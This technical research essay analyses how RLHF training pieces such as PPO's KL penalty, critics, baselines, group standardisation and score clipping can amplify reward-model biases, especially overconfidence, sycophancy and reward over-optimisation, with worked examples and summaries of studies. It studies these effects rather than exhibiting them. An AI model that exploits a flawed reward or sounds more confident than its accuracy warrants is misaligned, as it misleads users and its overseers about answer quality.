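The same bonus also makes the stated number less informative. Suppose the reference model writes 9 after 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and 3 otherwise, which gives an AUC of 0.65. If the bonus is the same for right and wrong answers, then at $\beta = 0.05$ the shares rise to 95% and 83%, and the AUC falls to 0.56. At $\beta = 0.01$ practically every answer ends in 9, and the AUC is 0.5. A reward model that gave some credit for honest numbers would reduce this effect. After a wrong answer, the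 3 would become more likely whenever the extra credit for writing it instead of the 9 was larger than the bonus for the 9.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for single tokens, replacing the score with the expected future reward after each token. A confidence number comes at the very end of the response, with almost nothing between it and the score, so the example also applies to that one token.

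### Does the trait have to cause the higher score?

It doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same optimum to study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but their result holds for any trait. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's responses that have the trait. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over those responses, and $m_0$ the average over the rest. Then the trait's share changes by

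$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

In the example with two endings and $\beta = 0.05$, this gives the rise of 38 percentage points, from 50% to 88%. The sign of the change depends only on whether responses with the trait tend to have higher exponentiated scores, whatever the reason. If the reference model's confident answers are also its better ones, even an unbiased reward model will make the policy more confident, so a rise in confidence does not by itself show that the reward model is biased.

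The exponential also gives outliers a lot of weight. When $\beta$ is small, a few confident responses with very high scores can make $m_1$ larger than $m_0$ even if confident responses score lower on average. Shapira and colleagues construct such a counterexample, so comparing mean scores can give the wrong direction of change under strong optimisation.

Their experiments used mean scores anyway. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed had the higher mean score. They then sampled $N$ responses per prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-$N$). As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and rarer on the others.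 Best-of-$N$ involves no training, so this result supports the account of selection by score but is weaker evidence about PPO. They did find more sycophancy in a PPO-trained checkpoint than in the model it started from, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of everything else that changed.

### What one update does

PPO never computes $\pi^*$. It takes many small steps, each of which follows an estimate of the gradient of the objective. For the score part of the objective, that gradient is

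$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \text{Cov}_{\pi}\big(R,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second equality holds because probabilities always sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses is zero. A covariance of a sum is a sum of covariances, and $c(x)$ is constant for a given prompt, so its covariance is zero. What the error adds to the expected update is

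$$\text{Cov}_{\pi}\big(b(x,y),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

In a finite batch the offset does not cancel exactly. It leaves noise behind, which is one reason for subtracting a mean.

For the two endings, let a single parameter $\theta$ be the log-odds of writing 9, and let $p$ now be the current probability of the 9. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the 9 and $-p$ for the 3. The push on $\theta$ is then

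$$p\,(1-p)\,b_9 - (1-p)\,p\,b_3 = p\,(1-p)\,\Delta b$$

With $\Delta b = 0.1$, the push is 0.025 at $p = 0.5$, 0.009 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.99$. The bias therefore moves the policy most when $p$ is near 0.5. It has little effect on a model that already writes 9 nearly every time. A model that almost never writes 9 also changes little at first, because PPO can only reinforce what the policy samples.

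Adding the KL penalty changes the push to

$$p\,(1-p)\,\big[\Delta b - \beta\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

This is zero when the log-odds have moved by $\Delta b/\beta$, the same optimum as before. The factor $p(1-p)$ does not change the optimum, but it makes learning very slow when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Under plain gradient ascent with a fixed step size, ignoring the penalty, getting from 50% to 99.995% takes about 2,000 times as many steps as getting from 50% to 88%. The real slowdown is probably milder, since optimisers such as Adam, which Leng and colleagues used, rescale small gradients.

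A language model also uses the same parameters to produce its confidence number on every prompt, so an update that makes a 9 more likely after one answer tends to make it more likely after others. The bonus for a high number favors higher numbers on every prompt that asks for a confidence number, so these updates should reinforce each other, whereas evidence that a 3 was appropriate is specific to the question.

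### Why real runs stop short

The 88% and 99.99% are limits. Leng and colleagues ran only 40 rounds of PPO, going through 20,480 prompts once in batches of 512, while Huang and colleagues ran about 1,950. In the runs that included requests for a confidence score, only a quarter of the single-turn prompts contained one, so at most about 5,000 responses in the whole run could directly train the policy on what score to give.

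The policy's learning rate was also small, at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Llama and $1 \times 10^{-7}$ for Mistral. Llama had both the weaker KL penalty and the larger learning rate, so the same gap in scores should move it further than Mistral.

Clipping lets the policy change quickly. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the probability of a 9 can rise from 50% to 60% in one round, then to 72%, then to 86%, so clipping alone would let it pass 88% in four rounds. Over 40 rounds, the learning rate and the small number of relevant prompts are more plausible limits than clipping.

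So the odds formula gives the direction of the change and an upper limit on its size for this simple case, but it does not predict the result of a given run. Shapira and colleagues make the same reservation, describing PPO as approximating the optimum only near convergence.

### How the score reaches earlier tokens

Generalised advantage estimation decides how much of the final score the earlier tokens receive. Leaving out the KL penalties, the advantage of token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens works out as

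$$A_t = \lambda^{T-t} R(x,y) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\, V(x, y_{<t+k}) \;-\; V(x, y_{<t})$$

The weights on $R$ and on the later predictions $V$ add up to one. When $\lambda = 1$, the middle term is zero. When $\lambda$ is less than 1, the critic's later predictions replace part of the score, which is called bootstrapping.

The score's weight shrinks quickly with distance from the end of the response. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) describes $\lambda = 0.95$ as the usual default in RLHF. At that setting, the weight is 0.95 one token before the end, 0.49 fourteen tokens before it, and 0.006 a hundred tokens before it. *Le Critique* (2026) set $\lambda$ to about 0.99989 to keep 40% of the score for the first token of an 8,192-token response.

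This matters for stated confidence because the number comes at the end of the response. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a closing "9" receives 95% of its credit directly from the score. An answer given two hundred tokens earlier receives almost none directly, so its credit depends on how well the critic's value estimates reflect whether the answer was right. If they reflect this poorly, PPO would learn which number the reward model scores highly sooner than it learns which answers are correct.

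### What a critic copied from the reward model adds

A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model, as in Huang et al. and Zheng et al., has been trained only on finished responses but must score unfinished ones.

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance traced a failure of PPO to this mismatch. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition maths problems through long written reasoning. A fixed rule gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, regardless of length, and they used no KL penalty. The responses still became much shorter, and performance fell. The copied critic gave low values to early, incomplete text and higher values near the end. PPO counted each rise in value as credit, and the earliest tokens received the most.

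Their main remedy was to train the critic to convergence on responses from the fixed starting policy before PPO began. On problems from the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, plain PPO solved 5.6% at the first attempt and PPO with the pretrained critic solved 29.4%. Using $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's training targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy raised this to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. *T1* (2026), a system for training agents that work in a computer terminal, also warmed up the critic before the policy's first step in its main run.

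Whether a bad critic merely adds noise or actually pushes the policy in the wrong direction depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the only prediction in the advantage is $V(x,y_{<t})$, which depends on the text before the token and not on the token itself. Its contribution to the expected update is

$$V(x,y_{<t}) \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid x,y_{<t})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x,y_{<t}) = V(x,y_{<t})\;\nabla_\theta \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid x,y_{<t}) = 0$$

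where $a$ runs over the possible next tokens. However wrong the critic is, its errors average out. (Strictly, this holds for the first step on a fresh batch, before clipping has any effect.) *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the estimate at $\lambda = 1$ as unbiased. With $\lambda$ below 1, the advantage also contains predictions made after the token, and those do depend on it. If the critic overvalues text that contains a certain token, the policy learns to write that token more.

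When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in the value function's predictions after the token can bias the calculation. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) treat these predictions as a source of bias in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. Yuan and colleagues argue that any value function can be used without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the prediction made before the token. The later predictions are still in its last line, and the claim would hold if they were exact.

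A critic copied from a biased reward model starts out with the same bias. Suppose the reward model penalises "I'm not sure", and a response opens with those words two hundred tokens before its end. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the direct weight of the final score on the hedge is below 0.01%. Nearly all the credit or blame for the hedge comes from the critic, whose prediction drops as soon as the hedge appears. For a confidence number just before the end marker, 95% comes from the score and 5% from the critic.

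Replacing the reward model with a repaired one might therefore not be enough. If the critic still came from the old reward model, PPO would keep penalising early hedges until the critic had relearned their value. That period may be short, since Leng and colleagues, for example, set the critic's learning rate 10 to 18 times higher than the policy's. I expect this matters more for hedges in prose than for closing numbers, but none of these studies tested it.

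Larger batches do not reduce bias. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On short maths problems, once batches reached 1,024 responses, GRPO outperformed the PPO variant that relied most on its critic but only matched the variants that relied on it less. They attribute this to larger batches averaging away GRPO's noise but leaving the critic's bias in place. Larger batches also leave in place the effect of a bonus in the score itself, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction for the update.

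Setting $\lambda = 1$ is not always best. In the maths experiments by Yuan and colleagues, $\lambda = 0.95$ and $0.99$ for the policy gave 41.3% and 41.9%, while $\lambda = 1$ gave 29.4%. With a well-trained critic, the reduction in noise outweighed the small added bias. *Le Critique* and *T1* nonetheless used $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A bonus can do more than add an unwanted trait. It can make the policy worse overall while its score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. Suppose the reference model writes three responses to a prompt, equally often: a sound answer in cautious words (quality 0.1, no bonus), a weaker answer that sounds certain (quality 0, bonus 0.3), and a garbled one (quality −1, no bonus). The optimal policy at different values of $\beta$ is then:

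| $\beta$ | Sound, cautious | Weaker, certain | Garbled | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 39% | 48% | 13% | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| 0.25 | 31% | 69% | 0.4% | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 98% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.00 |

At first the policy mostly learns to avoid the garbled response, so quality improves. Once that response is gone, the remaining difference in score comes from the bonus, so further optimisation replaces the sound answer with the weaker one.

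Gao and colleagues (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off and fell. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no simple scaling law for its effect.

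Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons in the training data, $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may use, and $p$ the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. The gain in true reward over the starting policy is then at most

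$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The two limits have a common origin. Picking the best of $n$ normal draws raises the score by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ and the KL divergence by about $\log n$, which explains the square root of $K$. But $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ responses, which limits how many the data can help the policy choose among. Past that point, extra KL divergence adds no more true reward and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the ceiling on true reward very slowly. With $p = 1/2$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 25%.

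Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted well, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%. But they optimised by best-of-$N$ and by reweighting the starting policy directly, so we don't yet know how closely PPO follows the curve.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes also helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied a single proxy, whereas *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model and a policy repeatedly, again with a gold model as the rater. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimisation never disappeared. Some developers bound the reward instead, so that very high scores bring no further gain.

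These results are limited as evidence about overconfidence because all three studies treat the gold model as right by definition, so the only errors are those the proxy makes in imitating it. Raters themselves can prefer confident answers, and then more comparisons teach the reward model that preference more accurately. Shapira and colleagues find that even with unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the raters' choices exactly, a trait still scores higher whenever the raters' log-odds favour it on average. If the gold model also gave confident answers higher scores, the policy's growing confidence would count as an improvement in quality in these experiments.

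## Which errors do baselines and normalisation remove, and which do they enlarge?

Subtracting a baseline can stop an error shared by all responses to a prompt from affecting the policy's updates, but it can't remove a bonus that differs between those responses. Normalisation also divides the scores by a standard deviation, which shrinks or enlarges the bonus depending on which scores are used to calculate it.

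Take two responses to one prompt, and let $B$ be any baseline that is the same for both. Their advantages differ by

$$(R_1 - B) - (R_2 - B) = R_1 - R_2 = \Delta q + \Delta b$$

so a confident response keeps its whole lead over a hedged one.

### What each baseline cancels

| Baseline | Source | What it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed constant | Scores from before training | The average level of the scores at that time |
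| Moving average | Mean scores of past batches | The average level, with a delay |
| Batch mean | Scores in the current batch | The current average level |
| Per-prompt mean | Several responses to the same prompt | The prompt-level offset, plus the average quality and average bonus for that prompt |
| Critic | Prediction from the prompt and the text so far | The offset and the value of the text already written, as far as the critic has learned to predict them |

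A fixed constant, a moving average and a batch mean are each one number for all prompts, so they leave differences between prompts in the advantages. A moving average also lags. If the batch mean rises by 0.1 points a round and the newest batch has a weight of one tenth, the average settles 0.9 points behind. As a baseline, this lag adds only noise. (In PPO-C, a moving average is part of the reward itself and works differently.)

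A constant shift in the reward model's scores does matter when some responses receive a fixed score, such as the −1 that Huang and colleagues gave to unfinished summaries. If the reward model's scores averaged −3, an unfinished summary would score higher than a typical finished one. Huang and colleagues avoid this by shifting the scores so that human-written summaries average zero.

Methods differ in the per-prompt baseline they subtract from a response's score. GRPO uses the mean score of the whole group, which includes the response's own score and so shrinks the expected advantage by a factor of $1 - 1/k$ for $k$ responses. RLOO, another method without a critic, averages only the other responses' scores, which avoids the shrinkage. ReMax uses the score of the response that the policy writes when it always picks its most likely token. None of these baselines removes the gap between a confident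 and a hedged response.

A reward error that favours one token over another also survives a perfect critic. Suppose the policy writes a 9 with probability $p$ and a 3 otherwise, and the reward model wrongly gives the 9 a bonus of $\Delta b$. The critic predicts the average bonus, $p\,\Delta b$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the bonus adds $(1-p)\,\Delta b$ to the advantage of the 9 and $-p\,\Delta b$ to that of the 3. At $p = 0.9$ and $\Delta b = 0.1$ these are 0.01 and −0.09, which still differ by the full 0.1. The average advantage is zero whatever the size of the bonus, so a zero average doesn't show that the reward is unbiased.

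### One batch, worked through

Suppose a batch has two prompts, each with a confident and a hedged response. The reward model scores the two responses to each prompt 0.4 points apart, and it scores responses to one prompt 4 points higher than responses to the other. The two responses to a prompt are equally good, so the 0.4-point gap is bias, while the 4-point gap between prompts is offset.

| Response | Score | Minus batch mean | Minus prompt mean | Whitened over the batch | Standardised within the group |
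|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, confident | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.09 | 1 |
| A, hedged | 4.6 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.90 | −1 |
| B, confident | 1.0 | −1.8 | 0.2 | −0.90 | 1 |
| B, hedged | 0.6 | −2.2 | −0.2 | −1.09 | −1 |
| Gap within a prompt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

Subtracting the batch mean of 2.8 leaves the hedged answer to A with a large positive advantage and the confident answer to B with a large negative one. These advantages are harmless on average, but they make the updates very noisy. If the policy samples only one response per prompt, and is equally likely to be confident or hedged, each response pushes the log-odds of confidence by half its advantage, upwards if the response is confident and downwards if it is hedged.

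- If A gets a confident response and B a hedged one, the total push is 2.2 towards confidence.
- If A gets a hedged response and B a confident one, it is 1.8 towards hedging.
- If both get the same kind, the pushes cancel.

The push towards confidence averages 0.1 over the four equally likely cases, and this average comes from the bias. The offset produces swings about twenty times as large. Subtracting each prompt's expected score (4.8 for A and 0.8 for B) instead of the batch mean gives a push of 0.2 in every case. This is twice the earlier average because the batch mean of two responses included each response's own score. So a better baseline helps the policy learn the bias more reliably, just as it helps the policy learn real differences in quality.

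Whitening the batch divides the gap by the standard deviation, 2.01, which roughly halves it. Nearly all of that standard deviation comes from the offset, so the offset weakens whatever the scores contain about the responses, whether bias or quality.

### Dividing by the spread within a group

Group standardisation has the opposite effect. With two responses to a prompt, the results are always 1 and −1, so a bias of 0.004 points would count for as much as one of 0.4. More generally, if the responses are equally good and a share $s$ of them are confident, the group's standard deviation is $\Delta b\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, and the gap after division is

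$$\frac{\Delta b}{\Delta b\,\sqrt{s(1-s)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}$$

The size of the bonus cancels. With seven confident responses out of eight, the gap is 3.0.

When the responses also differ in quality, the bonus gets less weight. Suppose prompt A has two good responses, scoring 5.0 and 4.6, and two poor ones, scoring 3.0 and 2.6. The standard deviation is 1.02, so the 0.4 gap between confident and hedged responses stays close to 0.4 after standardisation. Group standardisation therefore gives the bonus about five times as much weight when the responses are equal in quality. That includes questions the policy always gets wrong, where a confident answer does the most harm.

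In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to group standardisation for a related reason. They argue that when all the responses to a prompt score about the same, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantage explodes. The advantage is in fact bounded, because none of $k$ numbers can lie more than $\sqrt{k-1}$ standard deviations from their mean, a limit of 1.7 for a group of four and 2.6 for a group of eight. But the factor that multiplies small differences in score grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks, so a tiny bias can become a full-sized advantage.

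They also prove that the standardised advantage is a biased estimate, because its divisor depends on the same few responses as its numerator. "Biased" is meant here in the statistical sense of wrong on average, which is different from score bias. They instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more, so that the divisor is nearly constant. This makes the estimate more accurate, but the advantage being estimated still contains the bonus.

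REINFORCE++ with baseline keeps small gaps small by subtracting each group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the example had a third prompt, with a right answer that scores 4.0 and a wrong one that scores 0.0, group standardisation would turn these scores into 1 and −1, as it does on the other prompts. The 0.4 points of bias on those prompts would then count as much as the 4 points of quality on this one. REINFORCE++ with baseline would give gaps of 0.34 and 3.4, which preserves the ratio.

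Hu and colleagues compared their method with others on ordinary RLHF. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, using a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to about 700,000 comparisons. They then scored the policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Baseline | Divisor | Score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
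| REINFORCE++ | 1 | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | Group mean | Group standard deviation | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | Mean of the other responses | None | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1, plus the greedy response | Score of the greedy response | None | 45.1 | 805 |

REINFORCE++ and GRPO practically tied, but GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose much faster during training. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO was exploiting the reward model. Their interpretation fits the arithmetic above, since dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small differences, including errors. But GRPO also sampled four responses per prompt and handled the KL penalty differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

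Their experiments on reasoning show larger differences. After training on only 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, GRPO solved 95% of them, but its success rate on the 2025 problems was 0.4% even with 16 attempts at each. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training problems and 40% on the new ones. In a test of solving maths problems with Python, REINFORCE++ with baseline averaged 24.1% across five sets of problems, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO with a critic. The reward in these reasoning tasks came from automatic checks of the answers, so there was no reward model that could give higher scores to a confident tone. The results are evidence that the divisor affects generalisation, but they don't show what it does to a biased score.

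### When rescaling changes the KL penalty

Dividing the scores can also change how far the policy moves from the reference model, because dividing every score by a constant has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that constant. If a developer divides the raw score by $\sigma$ and then subtracts the KL penalty, the penalty's effective weight is $\beta\sigma$. At the optimum, a bonus of $\Delta b$ then multiplies the odds of a confident response by $\exp(\Delta b/(\beta\sigma))$.

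In the earlier example, an answer can end in 9 or 3, with a gap of 0.1 points and $\beta = 0.05$. If $\sigma$ is 2, the odds of the 9 grow by a factor of 2.7, and its share rises from 50% to 73%. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, with the same reward model and stated $\beta$, the odds grow by a factor of 55 and the share rises to 98%.

Rescaling is useful because reward models differ in the spread of their scores, so the same $\beta$ can mean a strong penalty with one and a weak penalty with another. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the scores had an average standard deviation of 1.36 for the reward models with 2.8 billion parameters and 1.91 for those with 6.9 billion. Dividing by these numbers would put both on the same scale. At $\beta = 0.05$, this would have the same effect as keeping the raw scores and raising $\beta$ to 0.068 for the smaller models and 0.096 for the larger ones. However,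 under the Bradley-Terry model, the raw gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, and the rescaled gap no longer has that meaning.

The prompt-level offset also re-enters through the standard deviation $\sigma$, which is 2.01 in the worked batch and would be 0.2 without the offset. A reward model with larger offsets would therefore get a stronger effective penalty, even though the comparisons used to train it did not determine those offsets.

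Implementations differ in which responses they use to estimate the mean and standard deviation. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes PPO code that estimates both from the starting policy's responses and then holds them fixed, which keeps the effective penalty constant through the run. With a running or batch estimate, the penalty can drift. As the policy's responses become more alike, their scores may bunch together, which lowers $\sigma$ and weakens the penalty. The offset limits this effect. In the worked batch, a policy that always answered confidently would still have scores of 5.0 and 1.0, and $\sigma$ would be 2.0. The spread can also grow, as Zheng and colleagues found in a failing run where the scores developed a long tail.

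Liu and colleagues mention that some PPO code adjusts $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. This would partly correct for a change in $\sigma$. If the change weakens the effective penalty, the divergence rises and the code raises $\beta$ in response.

Rescaling doesn't change the balance between the reward model's score and the KL penalty if the penalty is already included in the number being divided, because both are divided by the same amount. This is normally the case when PPO rescales the per-token reward or the advantage. But many methods without a critic apply the KL penalty as a separate loss, so dividing the advantage changes the balance in the same way as dividing the raw score.

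| Method | What it rescales | Statistics | Where the KL penalty enters | Does $\sigma$ change the balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF and similar PPO code | Raw score | Fixed, from a calibration dataset | After rescaling | Yes |
| PPO-max | Raw score, which it also clips | Running mean and variance | After rescaling | Yes |
| OpenAI's code by Ziegler and colleagues | Per-token reward (optional) and advantage | Current minibatch | Before rescaling | No |
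| REINFORCE++ | Advantage | Whole batch | Before rescaling | No |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | Advantage, after subtracting the group mean | Whole batch | Separate loss | Yes |
| GRPO | Advantage | Responses to the same prompt | Separate loss | Yes, differently for each prompt |

The entry for OpenRLHF, a widely used open-source library, follows *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes fixed normalisation as the practice in most open-source PPO code. Zheng and colleagues recommend the PPO-max recipe, and Huang and colleagues document the OpenAI code.

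As its entry shows, GRPO can also magnify a bias by changing the KL penalty's effective weight from prompt to prompt. On prompt A, the group's standard deviation is 0.2, so the penalty has a fifth of its stated weight. On the prompt with scores of 4.0 and 0.0, the standard deviation is 2, so the penalty has twice its stated weight. The penalty therefore restrains the policy least on the prompts where the scores contain the least information about quality.

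### Subtracting a mean from every token

Subtracting a mean once from each response's score is harmless, but subtracting it from the reward of every token changes what the policy learns. The total subtracted then grows with the number of tokens, which penalises longer responses, or rewards them if the mean is negative.

The optional whitening step in OpenAI's code avoids an outright subtraction by adding the mean back, but a trace remains. With mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ over the tokens in a minibatch, the new reward is

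$$\frac{r_t - m}{s} + m = \frac{r_t}{s} + m\Big(1 - \frac{1}{s}\Big)$$

The last term is the same for every token, so its total grows with the length of the response. If responses have 30 tokens and a score of 3 on the final token, and we ignore the KL penalties, then $m$ is 0.1, $s$ is 0.54, and the last term is −0.086. Dividing by $s$ turns the score of 3 into 5.6, and a response that is 20 tokens longer loses 1.7 points on that new scale.

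This may explain a result that Huang and colleagues report without explaining. They trained summarisation policies of three sizes with and without this whitening, and GPT-3.5 compared the summaries with human-written ones. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well. A penalty on each token would produce this pattern, although Huang and colleagues did not test for one.

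The problem is more serious when a reward model scores parts of a response, because each part then has its own reward to normalise. Yin and colleagues trained a reward model to score short segments of text and used it in PPO with Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They compared four ways of normalising the segment rewards. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on Arena-Hard, both judged by GPT-4o.

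| Mean and standard deviation taken from | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 19.64% | 29.9% | 2,446 |
| All segments | 17.34% | 31.3% | 2,420 |
| The last segment of each response | 20.30% | 29.2% | 2,551 |
| Segments at the same relative position | 31.05% | 34.0% | 2,257 |

Before PPO, the model had scored 18.89% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Normalising by all segments left it below that score, and two of the other versions barely improved on it. Ordinary PPO with one score per response reached 27.05%. The successful version fitted the mean and standard deviation as functions of a segment's position, using 60,000 examples from the preference data:

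$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma$$

where $p$ is the segment's number divided by the number of segments in the response.

Yin and colleagues trace the failures to the structure of a typical answer. Opening phrases such as greetings score lower than the rest because they contain little information. Subtracting the mean of all segments makes their reward clearly negative, so the normalisation penalises a normal opening as much as the reward model does. PPO then trains the policy to leave these phrases out.

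The same position-based method would do little about a bias towards high confidence numbers. A line such as "Confidence: 9" comes last, so the method would subtract the typical reward of a final segment from its reward. It would subtract the same amount from the reward for "Confidence: 3", so the gap between the two would remain. The division could shrink or enlarge that gap, depending on how much the rewards of final segments usually vary.

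### Clipping extreme scores

Clipping limits normalised scores to a range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$:

$$\tilde{R} = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{R - \mu}{\sigma},\, -\delta,\, \delta\Big)$$

Score clipping is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios. Unlike a baseline, it can remove a bonus within a prompt, but only where both answers' scores fall beyond the same limit. With $\delta = 0.3$, one of the settings that Zheng and colleagues tested, the scores of both answers to A in the worked batch become 0.3, and those of both answers to B become −0.3. This removes the bonus but would also remove any difference in quality between answers to the same prompt, leaving only the offset between prompts.

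A prompt whose answers scored 3.0 and 2.6, close to the batch mean, would keep the gap between its scores. With strict clipping, the offset therefore determines which prompts the policy can use to learn anything about its responses. A wider clipping range preserves more information about quality but also more of the bias.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared ways of normalising and clipping rewards and advantages, using a 7-billion-parameter policy and mainly Chinese prompts. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made no clear difference to training. Normalising and clipping the scores made training steadier. Wider clipping limits let the policy change more and earn higher rewards later in the run, but those rewards did not correspond to better results in human evaluation. Clipping the advantages had a similar effect but was harder to tune.

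Even at $\delta = 0.3$, where training looked stable, the KL divergence and other warning signs kept rising, and the researchers expected the policy to collapse if training continued. A KL penalty of weight 0.05 did more to stabilise long runs. PPO-max combines that penalty with normalised, clipped scores, and its training stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

They observed the same early changes in response length and in how predictable the text was in every variant, whatever it did to the scores or advantages. They suggest that a bias in the reward model may be responsible. If so, normalisation and clipping failed to remove that bias, though this example does not concern confidence.

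### Was calibration measured?

None of these experiments compared the policy's confidence with its accuracy. Huang and colleagues plotted calibration for their reward models and found that the higher-scored of two responses was more likely to be the human choice when the gap between their scores was larger, but the probabilities implied by the gaps were still poorly calibrated. These plots cover only predictions of human preference, and a reward model could predict preferences perfectly while rewarding overconfidence.

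Zheng and colleagues tracked perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the text it writes. Perplexity fell as their unconstrained policy collapsed. The policy therefore became more confident, as measured by token probabilities, but human judges did not find its answers any better. Zheng and colleagues did not compare perplexity with the correctness of individual answers.

In Yin and colleagues' main PPO run, accuracy on MMLU barely changed, going from 70.41% to 70.42%. They did not ask the model for a confidence score with each answer, which would have shown whether its confidence also stayed the same.

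In their 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues noticed that their English reward model gave low scores to honest responses that admitted a lack of information, and high scores to some that sounded helpful but were wrong. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish, the reward model scored an inaccurate description above a reply that asked for more details. Human annotators later preferred the English PPO-max policy to its starting model on helpfulness, by 44% to 30%. Such a comparison can miss overconfidence, because annotators who don't know the facts may favour the more confident answer too.

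## Can baselines and normalisation cause overconfidence when the reward is sound?

Baselines and normalisation can both cause overconfidence when the reward is sound, but they affect different kinds of confidence. A baseline that is too low can make the policy concentrate on whichever responses it happens to sample, which raises its token probabilities even if those responses are no better than others. Group standardisation, in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, can push stated probabilities towards 0 and 1 even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Experiments on language models confirm the effect of this division. The evidence on low baselines comes mostly from toy problems, and several parts of PPO should weaken their effect.

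### A baseline that is too low

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, both worth exactly 1 point, and the policy writes each half the time. The rewards give no reason to prefer either, so the policy has no good reason to concentrate on one. One gradient step, with a step size of 1 on the log-odds, has the following effect:

| Baseline | Advantage of the sampled response | Its probability after the step |
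|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −1 | 38% |

When two responses both earn a reward of 1, a baseline of 0 makes the sampled response more likely, a baseline of 1 changes nothing, and a baseline of 2 makes the sampled response less likely. The average change in log-odds over the two responses is zero in all three cases, because a baseline does not alter the expected update. But the policy draws its next sample from the updated probabilities, so an early lead gained by chance can determine which responses it learns from later.

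Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call the effect of a low baseline "committal behaviour". They studied it in bandits, where a policy repeatedly picks one of a few options, or arms, and receives a reward for each pick. Their main example has three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy picked the zero-reward arm about 88% of the time and the best arm about 0.6% of the time. They trained it with natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides each update by the probability of the arm picked, so a rare pick causes a large step.

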